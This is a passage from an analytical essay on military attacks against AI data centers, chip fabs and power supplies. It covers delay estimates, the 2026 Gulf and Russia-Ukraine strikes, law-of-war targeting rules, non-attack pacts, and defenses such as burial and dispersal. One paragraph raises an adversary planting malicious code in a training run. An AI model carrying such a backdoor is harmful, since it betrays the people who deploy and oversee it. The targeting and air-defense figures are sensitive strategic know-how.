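Improvements in algorithms also make up for lost chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would make up for the loss of 90 percent of a country's compute in about 22 months, even if no new chips arrived. The estimate of the yearly gain is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about twofold to 37-fold.

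However, researchers need chips to run the experiments that help them find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that final training runs take only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. On that assumption, an attack would mostly destroy compute used to find better algorithms, but the 22-month estimate is calculated as if this loss would not slow their discovery.

The two models make different assumptions about how much AI research depends on compute. In the model of attacks, extra compute brings diminishing returns to research, so losing some of it does limited harm. AI systems also increasingly do the research themselves, and the resulting intelligence explosion soon overcomes the shortage. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only thing limiting better algorithms. This rules out an explosion driven by software alone and makes AI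 progress proportional to the growth of compute, so halving that growth halves progress. If compute stops growing, progress slows toward a halt.

One forecast measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It then applies OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. The dates are based on trends up to 2025 and may already be out of date, but the size of the delay is striking because it comes from an ordinary slowdown in spending, without any attack.

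If Whitfill and colleagues are right, stopping chip production for several years would delay AI by much more than the attack model's author expects. They acknowledge that their assumption that researchers add nothing is extreme, and they also work out a version in which researchers matter. Using the values they give for OpenAI in that version, I calculate that a lasting 90 percent cut in experimental compute would eventually leave algorithms about half as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

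### The timing problem

An attack on chip production works best early. Several years before superintelligence, most of the chips that will train it do not exist yet, so closing the plants deprives the project of most of the chips it needs. In the final months those chips are already running, so closing the plants has little effect. Attacks on data centers cause more delay when they come late. Destroying 90 percent of installed compute delays a project by nine months if it was about to finish, but by only a month and a half if it was 30 months away. However, the losses from a late attack are the easiest to make up, because by then the victim has the best algorithms and perhaps AI systems that can improve them further. This is why the author finds no attack in the last year before superintelligence that gains more than three years.

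Attacks would therefore delay AI the longest when a government has the least reason to want a delay. The paper finds that the value of attacking the supply chain levels off at about the time when powerful models provide the first solid evidence of danger. Few leaders would risk a war over a forecast, and MAIM's red line is too vague to help them much in deciding when to act.

### What the model leaves out

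The author assumes that the victim keeps to its original construction schedule whatever the cost. The victim could probably find the money. At Epoch AI's prices, rebuilding all 99 data center sites it tracks would cost about $690 billion, and Epoch AI expects the industry to be investing at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. But a government that had just lost dozens of sites might prefer to spend on air defense, or to negotiate. If it rebuilt more slowly, the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

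The author also expects an attack to frighten private investors and their insurers, and assumes that the government would replace any money they withdrew. That would be a large commitment, since AI investment already equals about 3 percent of American economic output and takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this investment will keep growing quickly after 2026, even in peacetime. If investors left and the government did not replace their money, investment would grow more slowly while the country was trying to recover, and the delay could be years longer.

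Keeping to schedule also requires data centers to house the new chips. If the attack had destroyed large campuses under construction, which can take years to rebuild, chips could pile up in warehouses, lengthening the delay.

The model does not include loss of staff, though researchers might emigrate, refuse to work under military control or die in the attacks. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, permanently losing half of the researchers would eventually leave algorithms about a third less efficient than they would otherwise have been. AI systems that could do the researchers' work would reduce this loss of efficiency, but they would need some of the surviving chips.

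Delaney raises the possibility that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States could then hesitate to use its own AI models for military purposes. Checking them would take time regardless of how many chips were destroyed, and no model of destroyed compute includes this delay.

Other simplifications make the delay look too long. An attack might destroy far less than 90 percent of a large country's compute. Some chips in damaged buildings would still work, and others would not be in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million may have been in operation. The other four million would have survived the loss of every data center in the world. A country could also rent compute from its allies.

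The factors that would lengthen the delay seem to outweigh those that would shorten it, especially if investors leave or if algorithmic progress depends on compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The estimate of one to five years therefore fits a rich and very determined defender better than it fits attacked countries in general.

### What the attacker would gain

A delay helps an attacker only if the attacker can use the time. China has about 10 percent of the compute delivered since 2022, and the United States has 72 percent. If China destroyed 90 percent of American compute and lost none of its own, it would have more than the United States for the first time. But if new compute kept arriving in both countries at the rate expected before the attack, when each country's total was doubling every ten months, the United States would be ahead again in about three weeks.

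China could keep its lead for longer by stopping the supply of American chips, but this would also hurt China, which still gets Nvidia chips from the same plants. The author considers an effective Chinese attack almost infeasible. The United States would probably retaliate. If it destroyed 90 percent of China's compute, it would again have about seven times as much as China, and each country would be left with a tenth of what it had before.

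## Whether attacks stay limited

If the United States and China destroyed each other's compute, the damage might not end there. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine governments climbing an escalation ladder one step at a time, which assumes that each side can stop where it chooses. Fear of retaliation, the laws of war, or an agreement to leave some targets alone might keep the attacks limited.

### Threats and strikes in the Gulf

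RUSI reads Iran's strikes on Amazon in March as an attempt to restore deterrence by making the war expensive for the United States and its Gulf allies. The strikes did not stop attacks on Iran, including on its data centers. On March 11 a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. A researcher at Georgia Tech says American or Israeli forces apparently fired it. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports that the United States and Israel struck at least two data centers in the city.

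The same day, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it would attack 29 offices and data centers in the Middle East run by seven American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. On March 31 it threatened 18 companies, saying that American technology firms helped to find people to assassinate. Seventeen were American and one, G42, was Emirati, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* suggested that Iran might be bluffing, because it had not gone beyond its first strikes on Amazon. But another drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

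Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In an article, the Iranian news agency Mehr singled out the campus among possible targets if fighting resumed. Mehr argued that a data center loses its civilian immunity once its computing power serves military aims as well as the economy.

In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, extended the threat to undersea cables and AI facilities if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). He also threatened oil infrastructure and named seven Gulf countries, according to Vedomosti. A week later the speaker of Iran's parliament told governments and investment funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aided attacks, or they would "face our enforcement" (NDTV Profit's *Iran Warns US Of Severe Retaliation,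 Threatens Critical Infrastructure Amid Regional Tensions*). By November 30, Rezaei was threatening data centers that American companies had not finished building, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

Iran's threats against data centers have grown much faster than its attacks on them. By early April, it had fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and the Georgia Tech researcher counts four that struck data centers. Iran may have spared other data centers so it could keep threatening them, or air defenses may have stopped the attacks. The researcher suspects that Iran hit some data centers simply because they were large, fragile and lightly defended.

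The threats have not clearly restrained Washington. After fighting resumed in July, the United States hit Iranian bridges, railways, energy sites and telecommunications networks, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. President Trump then threatened to destroy a bridge or power plant every time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. In November Iran was again firing at targets in Bahrain. Iran said it was aiming at American bases, according to Khaama Press' *Iran Attack Sets Fire at Civilian Industrial Facility in Bahrain*.

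Deterrence may have played some part in delaying a new attack on Iran in the autumn. Vedomosti cites American media reports that US military advisers had drawn up targets for a joint attack, possibly after the midterm elections on November 3. Iran was still warning against such an attack at the end of the month, but there is no public evidence of why the US had waited.

Rezaei predicted that strikes on Gulf data centers would bring down the American stock market. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about six analysts who spoke to CNN disagreed, expecting a sustained campaign to hurt the region's economies badly but spare the American one. If Washington shares their view, the threat probably has more effect on Gulf governments than on Washington, because they would suffer most of the damage and have some influence over how the United States uses its bases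 there.

### Answering in kind

Russia has hit warehouses and postal depots in Ukraine throughout the war. In October 2023, Russian missiles killed at least six workers at a depot near Kharkiv. In July 2026, Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment.

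Attacks on data centers followed the same pattern. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in late September and mockingly called the strikes a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, 2026). On October 8, after the first strike on Yandex, Zelensky said, "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026). A more literal translation is that Ukraine responds in a "mirror-like" way. According to the Armenian site Mitk, a senior official who knew about the operation said Ukraine wanted to show Russians that two could play this game.

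Russia continued its attacks, and on October 19 it hit Datagroup's data center with a ballistic missile. Ukraine had meanwhile shifted its attacks from Yandex to Sberbank and VK. Russia might have hit more sites without the Ukrainian response, but there is no sign that the response made either side more cautious.

Retaliating in kind put some limit on targets, since Ukraine justified its attack on Yandex by pointing to Russia's campaign against data centers. But whenever one side attacked a new kind of target, the other had a reason to do the same, so the range of acceptable targets grew.

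The United States and China would also struggle to agree on what counts as an equal response. If the United States destroyed Huawei's data center at Horinger and China destroyed Colossus 2 in return, each would lose one data center, but the United States would lose 14 times as much compute. As a share of each country's compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates of deliveries since 2022, the American loss would still be about twice as large. China could consider the exchange equal, while the United States felt entitled to another strike.

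Small errors of this kind compound. Suppose that each side overestimates its losses by a fifth and then inflicts as much damage as it believes it has suffered. The sixth response will do about three times as much damage as the first attack, even though neither side meant to escalate.

### Why two nuclear powers might behave differently

Neither exchange shows what two nuclear powers would do. Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, and both were already at war when they attacked data centers. A country that bombs an enemy's cities every week risks little more by also bombing a data center. A peacetime strike on a data center in the United States or China would start a war, so the attacker would risk far more than Iran or Ukraine did.

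Russia did not use its nuclear weapons after losing several data centers, so an attack on a data center doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But Yandex's supercomputers had no known role in Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia had no reason to think that losing them would let Ukraine dominate it. Leaders who believed that a strike had destroyed their only chance to keep up with a rival's superintelligence could react very differently.

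India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. They attacked each other's air bases and then accepted a ceasefire, which shows that nuclear powers can strike each other's territory and stop. But both countries had limited aims, whereas a state that attacked a rival's leading AI project would be trying to take away something the rival might consider vital to its future.

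### The test for a lawful target

The laws of war allow attacks only on *military objectives*. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions, and an object that fails either one is a civilian object. First, the object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. "Use" means what the enemy does with the object now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. Second, destroying, capturing or disabling the object must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

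Attackers have to apply the test to each target separately, so they cannot declare a country's whole energy sector or all its data centers to be military objectives. Political or economic gains do not count as a military advantage, and neither does the hope that civilian suffering will make the enemy give up.

The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on *precautions* requires an attacker to check what the target is and to choose weapons, timing and methods that reduce civilian harm where feasible.

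Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Those three still accept or are bound by many of its rules as customary law, including the definition of a military objective. The United States reads that definition broadly enough to include objects that help sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil sold to pay for the war. Most governments and legal scholars consider that connection too remote.

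The table applies the test to four kinds of target. The entries for fabs extend what legal scholars have written about warehouses and refineries.

| | Military objective | Civilian object | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud site with some military customers | If it processes intelligence or helps to plan operations | If it holds only records with no bearing on military operations | Whether damage to civilian servers in the same building counts |
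| Site that only trains AI | If it trains or updates AI for the enemy's forces | If it trains commercial models and there is no reliable sign of military use | Whether great computing power suggests a future military use |
| Fab | If it makes chips for weapons | If it makes chips only for ordinary commerce | Whether earnings that help to finance a war are enough |
| Power station | If it supplies a command post or a base | If it supplies no military user | How much of the harm from a blackout an attacker must foresee |

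### Cloud sites and AI training

Judging Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf depends heavily on facts that outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon is an Amazon customer, but it normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, and nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon used the sites Iran hit. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* therefore reaches no firm verdict on the strikes.

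Iran said it attacked the sites to find out what role they played in military and intelligence work. That reason counts against Iran, because an attacker has to establish a target's role before striking and must treat the target as civilian if in doubt.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a contract with the armed forces can make a data center a lawful target. Just Security's analysis says that the building itself must serve the military, regardless of its owner's contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy, argues that a contract can be enough to show an intended future military use. On that view, an attacker could lawfully target a data center before any soldier had used it.

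They also disagree about backups. If the enemy has copies of its data elsewhere, the West Point professors think destroying one site might bring no definite military advantage, so the site might not be a lawful target. Just Security's analysis says the site would still be a lawful target, but the smaller advantage would justify less harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says backups should not affect the assessment at all. If backups do matter, copying military data to several sites gives each site some legal protection.

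Under the prevailing view, a whole data center becomes a military objective once part of it has a military use. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would. Whether a strike on a large cloud site with one military customer was lawful could depend on whether that damage counts.

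Both positions give little weight to the effects most people would notice. Losing access to a bank account counts as an inconvenience unless it leads to something physical, such as hunger or missed medical treatment. Lawyers have not settled whether a service outage or lost data can count by itself. An outage across the Gulf could therefore cost businesses a great deal and still count for almost nothing legally.

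A site that only trains AI is the hardest to classify. It is a military objective if it trains systems for the enemy's armed forces, but Just Security's analysis says that having trained such a system in the past is not enough. If a company is training a general-purpose model there, an attacker would have to show that the armed forces intend to use the site. Just Security's later article says the evidence must be reliable enough to convince a reasonable commander, and rejects worst-case assumptions. The West Point professors take a broader view, suggesting that specialized computers with exceptional processing power could qualify as military objectives because of what they can do, if there are few alternatives and destroying them brings a definite military advantage.

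On the stricter view, the laws of war would prohibit a strike on a training site if the only justification were that its owner might one day build a dangerous superintelligence. The broader view could allow such a strike in some cases, especially if the country had only one such site. Governments that feared a rival's AI would be tempted to adopt the broader view, and their rivals could then use it to justify strikes on them.

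In peacetime, the attacker would first need a legal right to use force. The UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Few extend it to a danger that may arise later. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak even though a nuclear reactor has a more obvious connection to weapons than most data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM to action against Iran's nuclear program therefore offers little legal support for attacks on data centers.

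### Fabs and power stations

Kremniy EL in Bryansk is a fairly clear military target because it makes chips for Russian weapons. The case is less clear for TSMC's plants. Taiwan's armed forces need some of TSMC's chips for missiles, but most of its output goes into phones, cars and data centers. An attacker would have to examine each plant and show that its chips were going to the military. The possibility that a weapons maker might someday buy a plant's chips does not make the plant a target, just as storing ordinary electronics does not make a warehouse one.

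The American reading would expose TSMC's fabs to attack more than the usual reading would. Chip exports earn Taiwan a large part of its income, and China could use the reading Washington has long defended to argue that they sustained Taiwan's defense. China could not easily present that reading as its own view of the law, because it has joined the protocol and most parties reject the American reading.

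A power station that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. The attacker must still consider the foreseeable effects of a blackout, including interrupted hospital care and failed water treatment. Nuclear power stations and dams have extra protection because damaging them could release radiation or cause floods.

These rules would give less protection to a power plant on an AI campus. If the campus were a military objective, the plant would contribute to the same military activity, and destroying it would cut power to few homes. The law therefore gives an attacker another reason to strike the plant rather than the public grid, and makes a strike on the AI project easier to justify.

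### Whether the law restrains anyone

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's grid. In March it named Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, the defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The warrants cover attacks from October 2022 to at least March 2023 and allege war crimes and a crime against humanity.

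The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects. They added that, where a power facility might have been a military objective, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. So if an attacker blacked out a region to stop AI, a military use of the electricity would not excuse the harm to civilians.

None of the four men is in custody, and Russia does not recognize the court's authority. Russia's heaviest campaign against the grid came in the second winter after the warrants. The warrants may still deter some officials, since 125 countries have a duty to arrest anyone the court wants. But the United States, China, the UAE and Bahrain are not members, and Taiwan cannot join, so the court could not normally prosecute an attack on the largest AI campuses or on TSMC's main fabs.

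The law has more visibly shaped what governments say about their attacks than limited the attacks themselves. Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all defended strikes by linking the targets to the enemy's war effort, so each evidently saw some value in calling its targets military. These claims are hard to disprove because cloud companies seldom reveal which customers use which building.

Retaliation is not a legal defense either. The protocol forbids its parties, including Russia and Ukraine, from attacking civilian objects in *reprisal* (breaking a rule to make the enemy stop breaking it). Ukraine's attack on Yandex would be lawful only if the data centers were military objectives and the strikes met the other rules. Mitk reports that Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks the strikes probably broke the law. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both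 countries' justifications. Noone (2025) draws a sharp legal distinction between Russian strikes on Ukraine's power and heating systems and Ukrainian strikes on refineries that supply Russia's war effort.

The United States does not accept that customary international law bans all reprisals against civilian objects. But Just Security argues that Trump's threat to attack Iranian bridges and power plants fell outside the rules on reprisals, unless each one was a military objective. Only the victim of a violation may take reprisals, and only after warning the enemy and trying other means. The United States was not the victim of Iran's attacks on other countries' ships.

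Defenders also have a duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attack, such as keeping military data out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea has a separate data center for its armed forces. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that governments make many of the important decisions in peacetime, when they choose where to put data centers and how to protect them.

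Governments have practical reasons not to separate military from civilian computing. Commercial clouds offer more computing power than many armed forces can build for themselves, and their servers are spread across countries. Israel's military reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off a military unit's access in 2025. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might feel compelled to attack servers in a neutral country, which could bring that country into the war.

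### Agreements not to attack

India and Pakistan have the best-known pact of this kind. After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would attack its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries' leaders reached an informal understanding in 1985, and in December 1988 prime ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed an agreement. Each country promised not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, and not to help anyone else do so.

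India and Pakistan have a pact not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and other sites that hold nuclear material, whether civilian or military. The two governments have exchanged lists of these sites and their locations every January 1 since 1992, through a war in 1999 and later crises. There are no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

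India and Pakistan have not attacked each other's nuclear sites, even in the fighting of May 2025. Their pact against such attacks is only part of the explanation, since bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border and might bring nuclear retaliation. But the yearly exchange of site lists gives both governments an occasion to confirm the promise, and neither can claim it hit a listed site without knowing what was there.

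A similar pact on AI sites would have to define which sites it covered. It could include every site above a certain power capacity, and listing them would reveal little because satellites can find the largest data centers. The pact would also have to say whether it banned cyberattacks and attacks on a site's power supply. A ban on missiles alone would still allow most steps on the escalation ladder. A ban on sabotage would be harder to enforce, because the victim might not know who was responsible.

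Protecting sites abroad would be a separate problem. The United States could ask China to spare TSMC's fabs, but China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would be unlikely to accept them on an American or Taiwanese list of protected sites. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran, so protecting Stargate UAE would require another agreement.

The most serious obstacle is that some governments may want to keep the option of attacking. MAIM depends on the threat to disable a dangerous AI project, and a binding promise not to attack would remove that threat. A country that feared its rival's superintelligence would probably demand inspections or limits on training in return. Without either, it might agree only to spare data centers that served ordinary customers, but nobody can reliably tell those from training sites by looking at the buildings.

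A narrower promise might be easier to agree on. The two countries could commit to raising any complaint about an AI project through diplomatic channels and waiting a fixed number of days for an answer before acting. Each would keep its ability to attack, but the delay would reduce the risk of a strike based on a false report. A country would be most likely to break the promise if it believed the other would finish a superintelligence during the wait.

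Russia and Ukraine's experience in 2026 shows that announcing a limit on attacks achieves little without agreed terms. In September, Trump said both countries had agreed to spare each other's energy facilities (RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*), but the attacks continued. On October 11, he declared an immediate "energy ceasefire" but gave no details (The New Indian Express' *Trump says Russia and Ukraine reach ‘energy ceasefire’ but gives no details*, 2026). Zelensky had just offered to stop attacking Russian refineries if Russia spared Ukraine's energy system, and wanted "real guarantees" (Shafaq News' *Trump*).

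Ukraine reported a strike on a power plant in Kharkiv soon after the announcement, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Zelenskyy says Kharkiv power plant hit after Trump’s energy ceasefire*. Russia's large attack of November 3 came about three weeks later. The arrangement had no published list of protected sites and no known procedure for judging violations. India and Pakistan, by contrast, had signed a written agreement in peacetime, and they still took two more years to bring it into force.

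The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they are not publicly known to have discussed attacks on data centers, chip plants or their power supply. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides planned another exchange by November. Neither has announced any commitment not to attack such sites.

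The incident channel could still be useful if an important training run failed and one government suspected the other of sabotage. The first government could ask before retaliating, and the other could deny involvement or offer evidence of an accident. The first might not believe the answer, though, because a saboteur would also deny involvement.

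## Whether protection is possible and whether it calms the rivalry

A government that doubts its rival's promises can instead try to protect its AI infrastructure, either by blocking attacks or by limiting the losses when attacks get through. Protection costs money and sometimes slows AI work, and it may alarm the rival.

### Air defense and stronger buildings

The war with Iran has tested air defense on a large scale. According to Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, 2026, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones had hit something. Almost 95 percent hit nothing. Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, takes this as evidence that the Gulf states can defend AI data centers.

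The same 95 percent interception rate is less reassuring for a single campus. If 20 drones attack and each has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit is 64 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. Defenders would have to stop about 99.5 percent of drones to cut that chance to 10 percent. One drone would probably not destroy a campus of several large buildings, but two direct hits in March disrupted Amazon's services in the UAE for months.

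Attacking is also far cheaper than defending. Most outside estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone between $20,000 and $50,000, while a modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $30 billion to $50 billion, by Soliman's figures. At $40 billion, saving 1 percent of the campus would justify firing 100 Patriots. The owner's main problem is therefore that manufacturers cannot make enough interceptors. Ukraine shoots down many Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, but these cannot stop a ballistic missile.

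Gulf governments could place defenses around each large campus or rely on the national network that protects cities and bases. Soliman expects the national approach to be more expensive because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points. But a government that stations interceptors at a data center instead of a city might struggle to justify that choice after an attack. Soliman suggests that a 50-megawatt site serving local businesses may not warrant the same protection as a 5-gigawatt cluster. For the AI developer, an advantage of air defense is that it does not interfere with training.

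Operators can also make buildings harder to damage. They have long installed vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows against terrorists, but missiles had "not been the top priority", according to a security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). Russia's digital ministry now wants existing data centers to have camouflage, reinforced structures, jamming equipment and drone defenses. Its guidelines from October 2026 put sites in the top tier if their loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*.

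TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) reports an estimate by Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow, that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a data center. He compared this with losing 87 percent of the site's value in an attack. On those figures, the extra spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss over the life of the site by about 6 to 12 percentage points. It is probably worthwhile near Moscow but not in Iowa, where an attack is much less likely.

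### Building underground

Jones reports an estimate that an underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. The estimate comes from Larry Hall, whose Kansas company, Survival Condo, sells space in bunkers. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* puts the extra cost in Russia at 30 to 40 percent but doesn't make clear who calculated it.

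Both estimates suggest that an AI company could afford to build underground. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is planned to have about 4 million square feet of buildings. Burying that much space at an extra $1,000 per square foot would add $4 billion, about a tenth of the cost Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt campus. The Russian percentage gives a similar result if it applies to everything except the chips. But Hall's clients mostly want facilities smaller than a city block, and no company is known to have buried a gigawatt of AI chips.

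Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. A developer that opened its campus a year late could fall far behind. Underground sites are also harder to maintain and expand.

A buried campus would also need cooling equipment outdoors, so burial could save the chips without keeping the site running. That would still be valuable, because chips are the most expensive part and the owner could move them, as Yandex did with its supercomputers.

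Experts cited by UA.News expect Russia to build 5 to 10 underground data centers by 2031, each with a capacity of 5 to 10 MW. At most, these would total 100 MW, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Sites of that size are better suited to government databases and military systems than to training leading AI models.

Burying a site protects it well against drones but less well against the heaviest bombs. Only the United States is known to have a conventional bomb designed for targets as deep as Iran's main enrichment sites, and American agencies disagreed about how much damage it did there in 2025. An underground site would therefore protect American chips from China better than it would protect Chinese chips from the United States.

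### Spreading out the computing

A company can move a website by copying it to another server, but chips training a model have to keep exchanging results, which is harder when they are far apart.

For a model with a trillion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, a full set of updates takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 100 gigabits per second, which is fast by ordinary standards, would need 160 seconds to send it. If each training step lasts five seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Sending the updates within five seconds would take 3.2 terabits per second, which requires dedicated fiber-optic lines.

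The alternative is to compare results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining it with the others. If the groups in the example exchanged updates only every 500 steps, they would need an average of 6.4 gigabits per second. The copies diverge between updates, so developers have to combine them carefully or the model learns less from the same amount of computing.

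DiLoCo also worked well when some groups of chips dropped out. An attack on one of ten equal sites might therefore remove about a tenth of the project's computing power instead of halting the run. However, DeepMind's original experiments used very small models.

Developers have since tried both approaches on larger models. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, this took less than 1 percent of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that they could train models together. A training run across both sites can use more chips than one site can hold, but would not necessarily survive an attack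 on either.

*Reinforcement learning*, an increasingly important kind of training, is easier to divide among distant sites. A model attempts many tasks, and developers use the results to improve it. Each site can run attempts separately and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, using computers around the world. As developers devote more of their compute to such attempts, dispersing it should hinder AI work less.

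Dispersal makes air defense more expensive, since ten sites need ten sets of defenses. A country can also disperse a data center without hiding it. Colossus 2 would have to be divided among about 150 sites before each fell below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest size that intelligence services could probably track, according to one treaty proposal. Dividing it among ten or twenty sites would make a single strike much less damaging and leave all of them visible.

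### Copies and spare equipment

Copies are the cheapest protection for data. By 2022 Ukraine had moved, or was discussing moving, about 150 government registers or their backups to other countries, according to *Ucraina a început să mute baze de date sensibile în afara granițelor*. Russian missiles damaged a government data center in the first days of the invasion, but officials lost no data because they had backups. Some of the registers were very large, and engineers spent weeks designing and testing storage for them.

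Ukraine is considering a data center abroad with diplomatic status like an embassy's, an arrangement Estonia already uses to keep government data in Luxembourg. UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data* quotes a deputy minister as saying that work has begun, although the government has not made a final decision. Classified information would have to stay in Ukraine, along with a copy of everything else.

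An AI developer can easily back up a model, since a trillion parameters fit on a drive that one person can carry. Keeping copies in several countries makes the model more likely to survive bombing, but it also makes the model easier to steal, and theft might help a rival more than an attack would. The developer would also still need a working data center to run a surviving copy.

Spare chips would let an interrupted project resume, but at great expense. By Epoch AI's figures, a 10 percent reserve for a gigawatt campus would cost about $3 billion and lose value as better chips came out. Few companies would leave such a reserve idle while customers were waiting. It makes more sense to use the chips commercially and plan how to transfer them to an interrupted project in an emergency. Spare transformers and cooling equipment are more practical to keep in reserve because they cost much less and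 can prevent a small hit from closing a site full of working chips.

Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretsky, said the country had increased its equipment stocks and the number of repair crews for the winter. He told the broadcaster TSN, as quoted in Babel's *There are non-standard solutions*, that some of the country's digital systems should go underground, some into the cloud and some abroad, and that a few should be in all three. The government set aside 518.3 million hryvnias (just over $11 million) for protected backup data centers, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (Мамров (2026), in *Кабмин Украины выделил 11 млн долларов на резервные дата-центры*). That would buy servers for essential records but hardly any AI computing.

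### Distance and the homelands

Russian companies began moving their computing farther from Ukraine in 2023, after drones reached Moscow. The hosting company RUVDS said its customer numbers in Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Vladivostok had risen by more than 80 percent in a year, compared with 17 percent in European Russia, according to Lrytas' *Dėl ukrainiečių atakų rusų duomenų centrų klientai bėga už Uralo* (2023). But data centers beyond the Urals had almost no free capacity, and building more would take time. A former head of Yandex Ukraine told The Kyiv Independent in 2026 that around 80 percent of Russia's data centers were still in and around Moscow.

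Distance also protects less as weapons improve. In October 2025 Ukrainian drones reached Tyumen, which is farther east than Yekaterinburg. Four months earlier, Ukraine had used drones that its agents brought into Russia to attack bomber bases deep inside the country, including one in Siberia over 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

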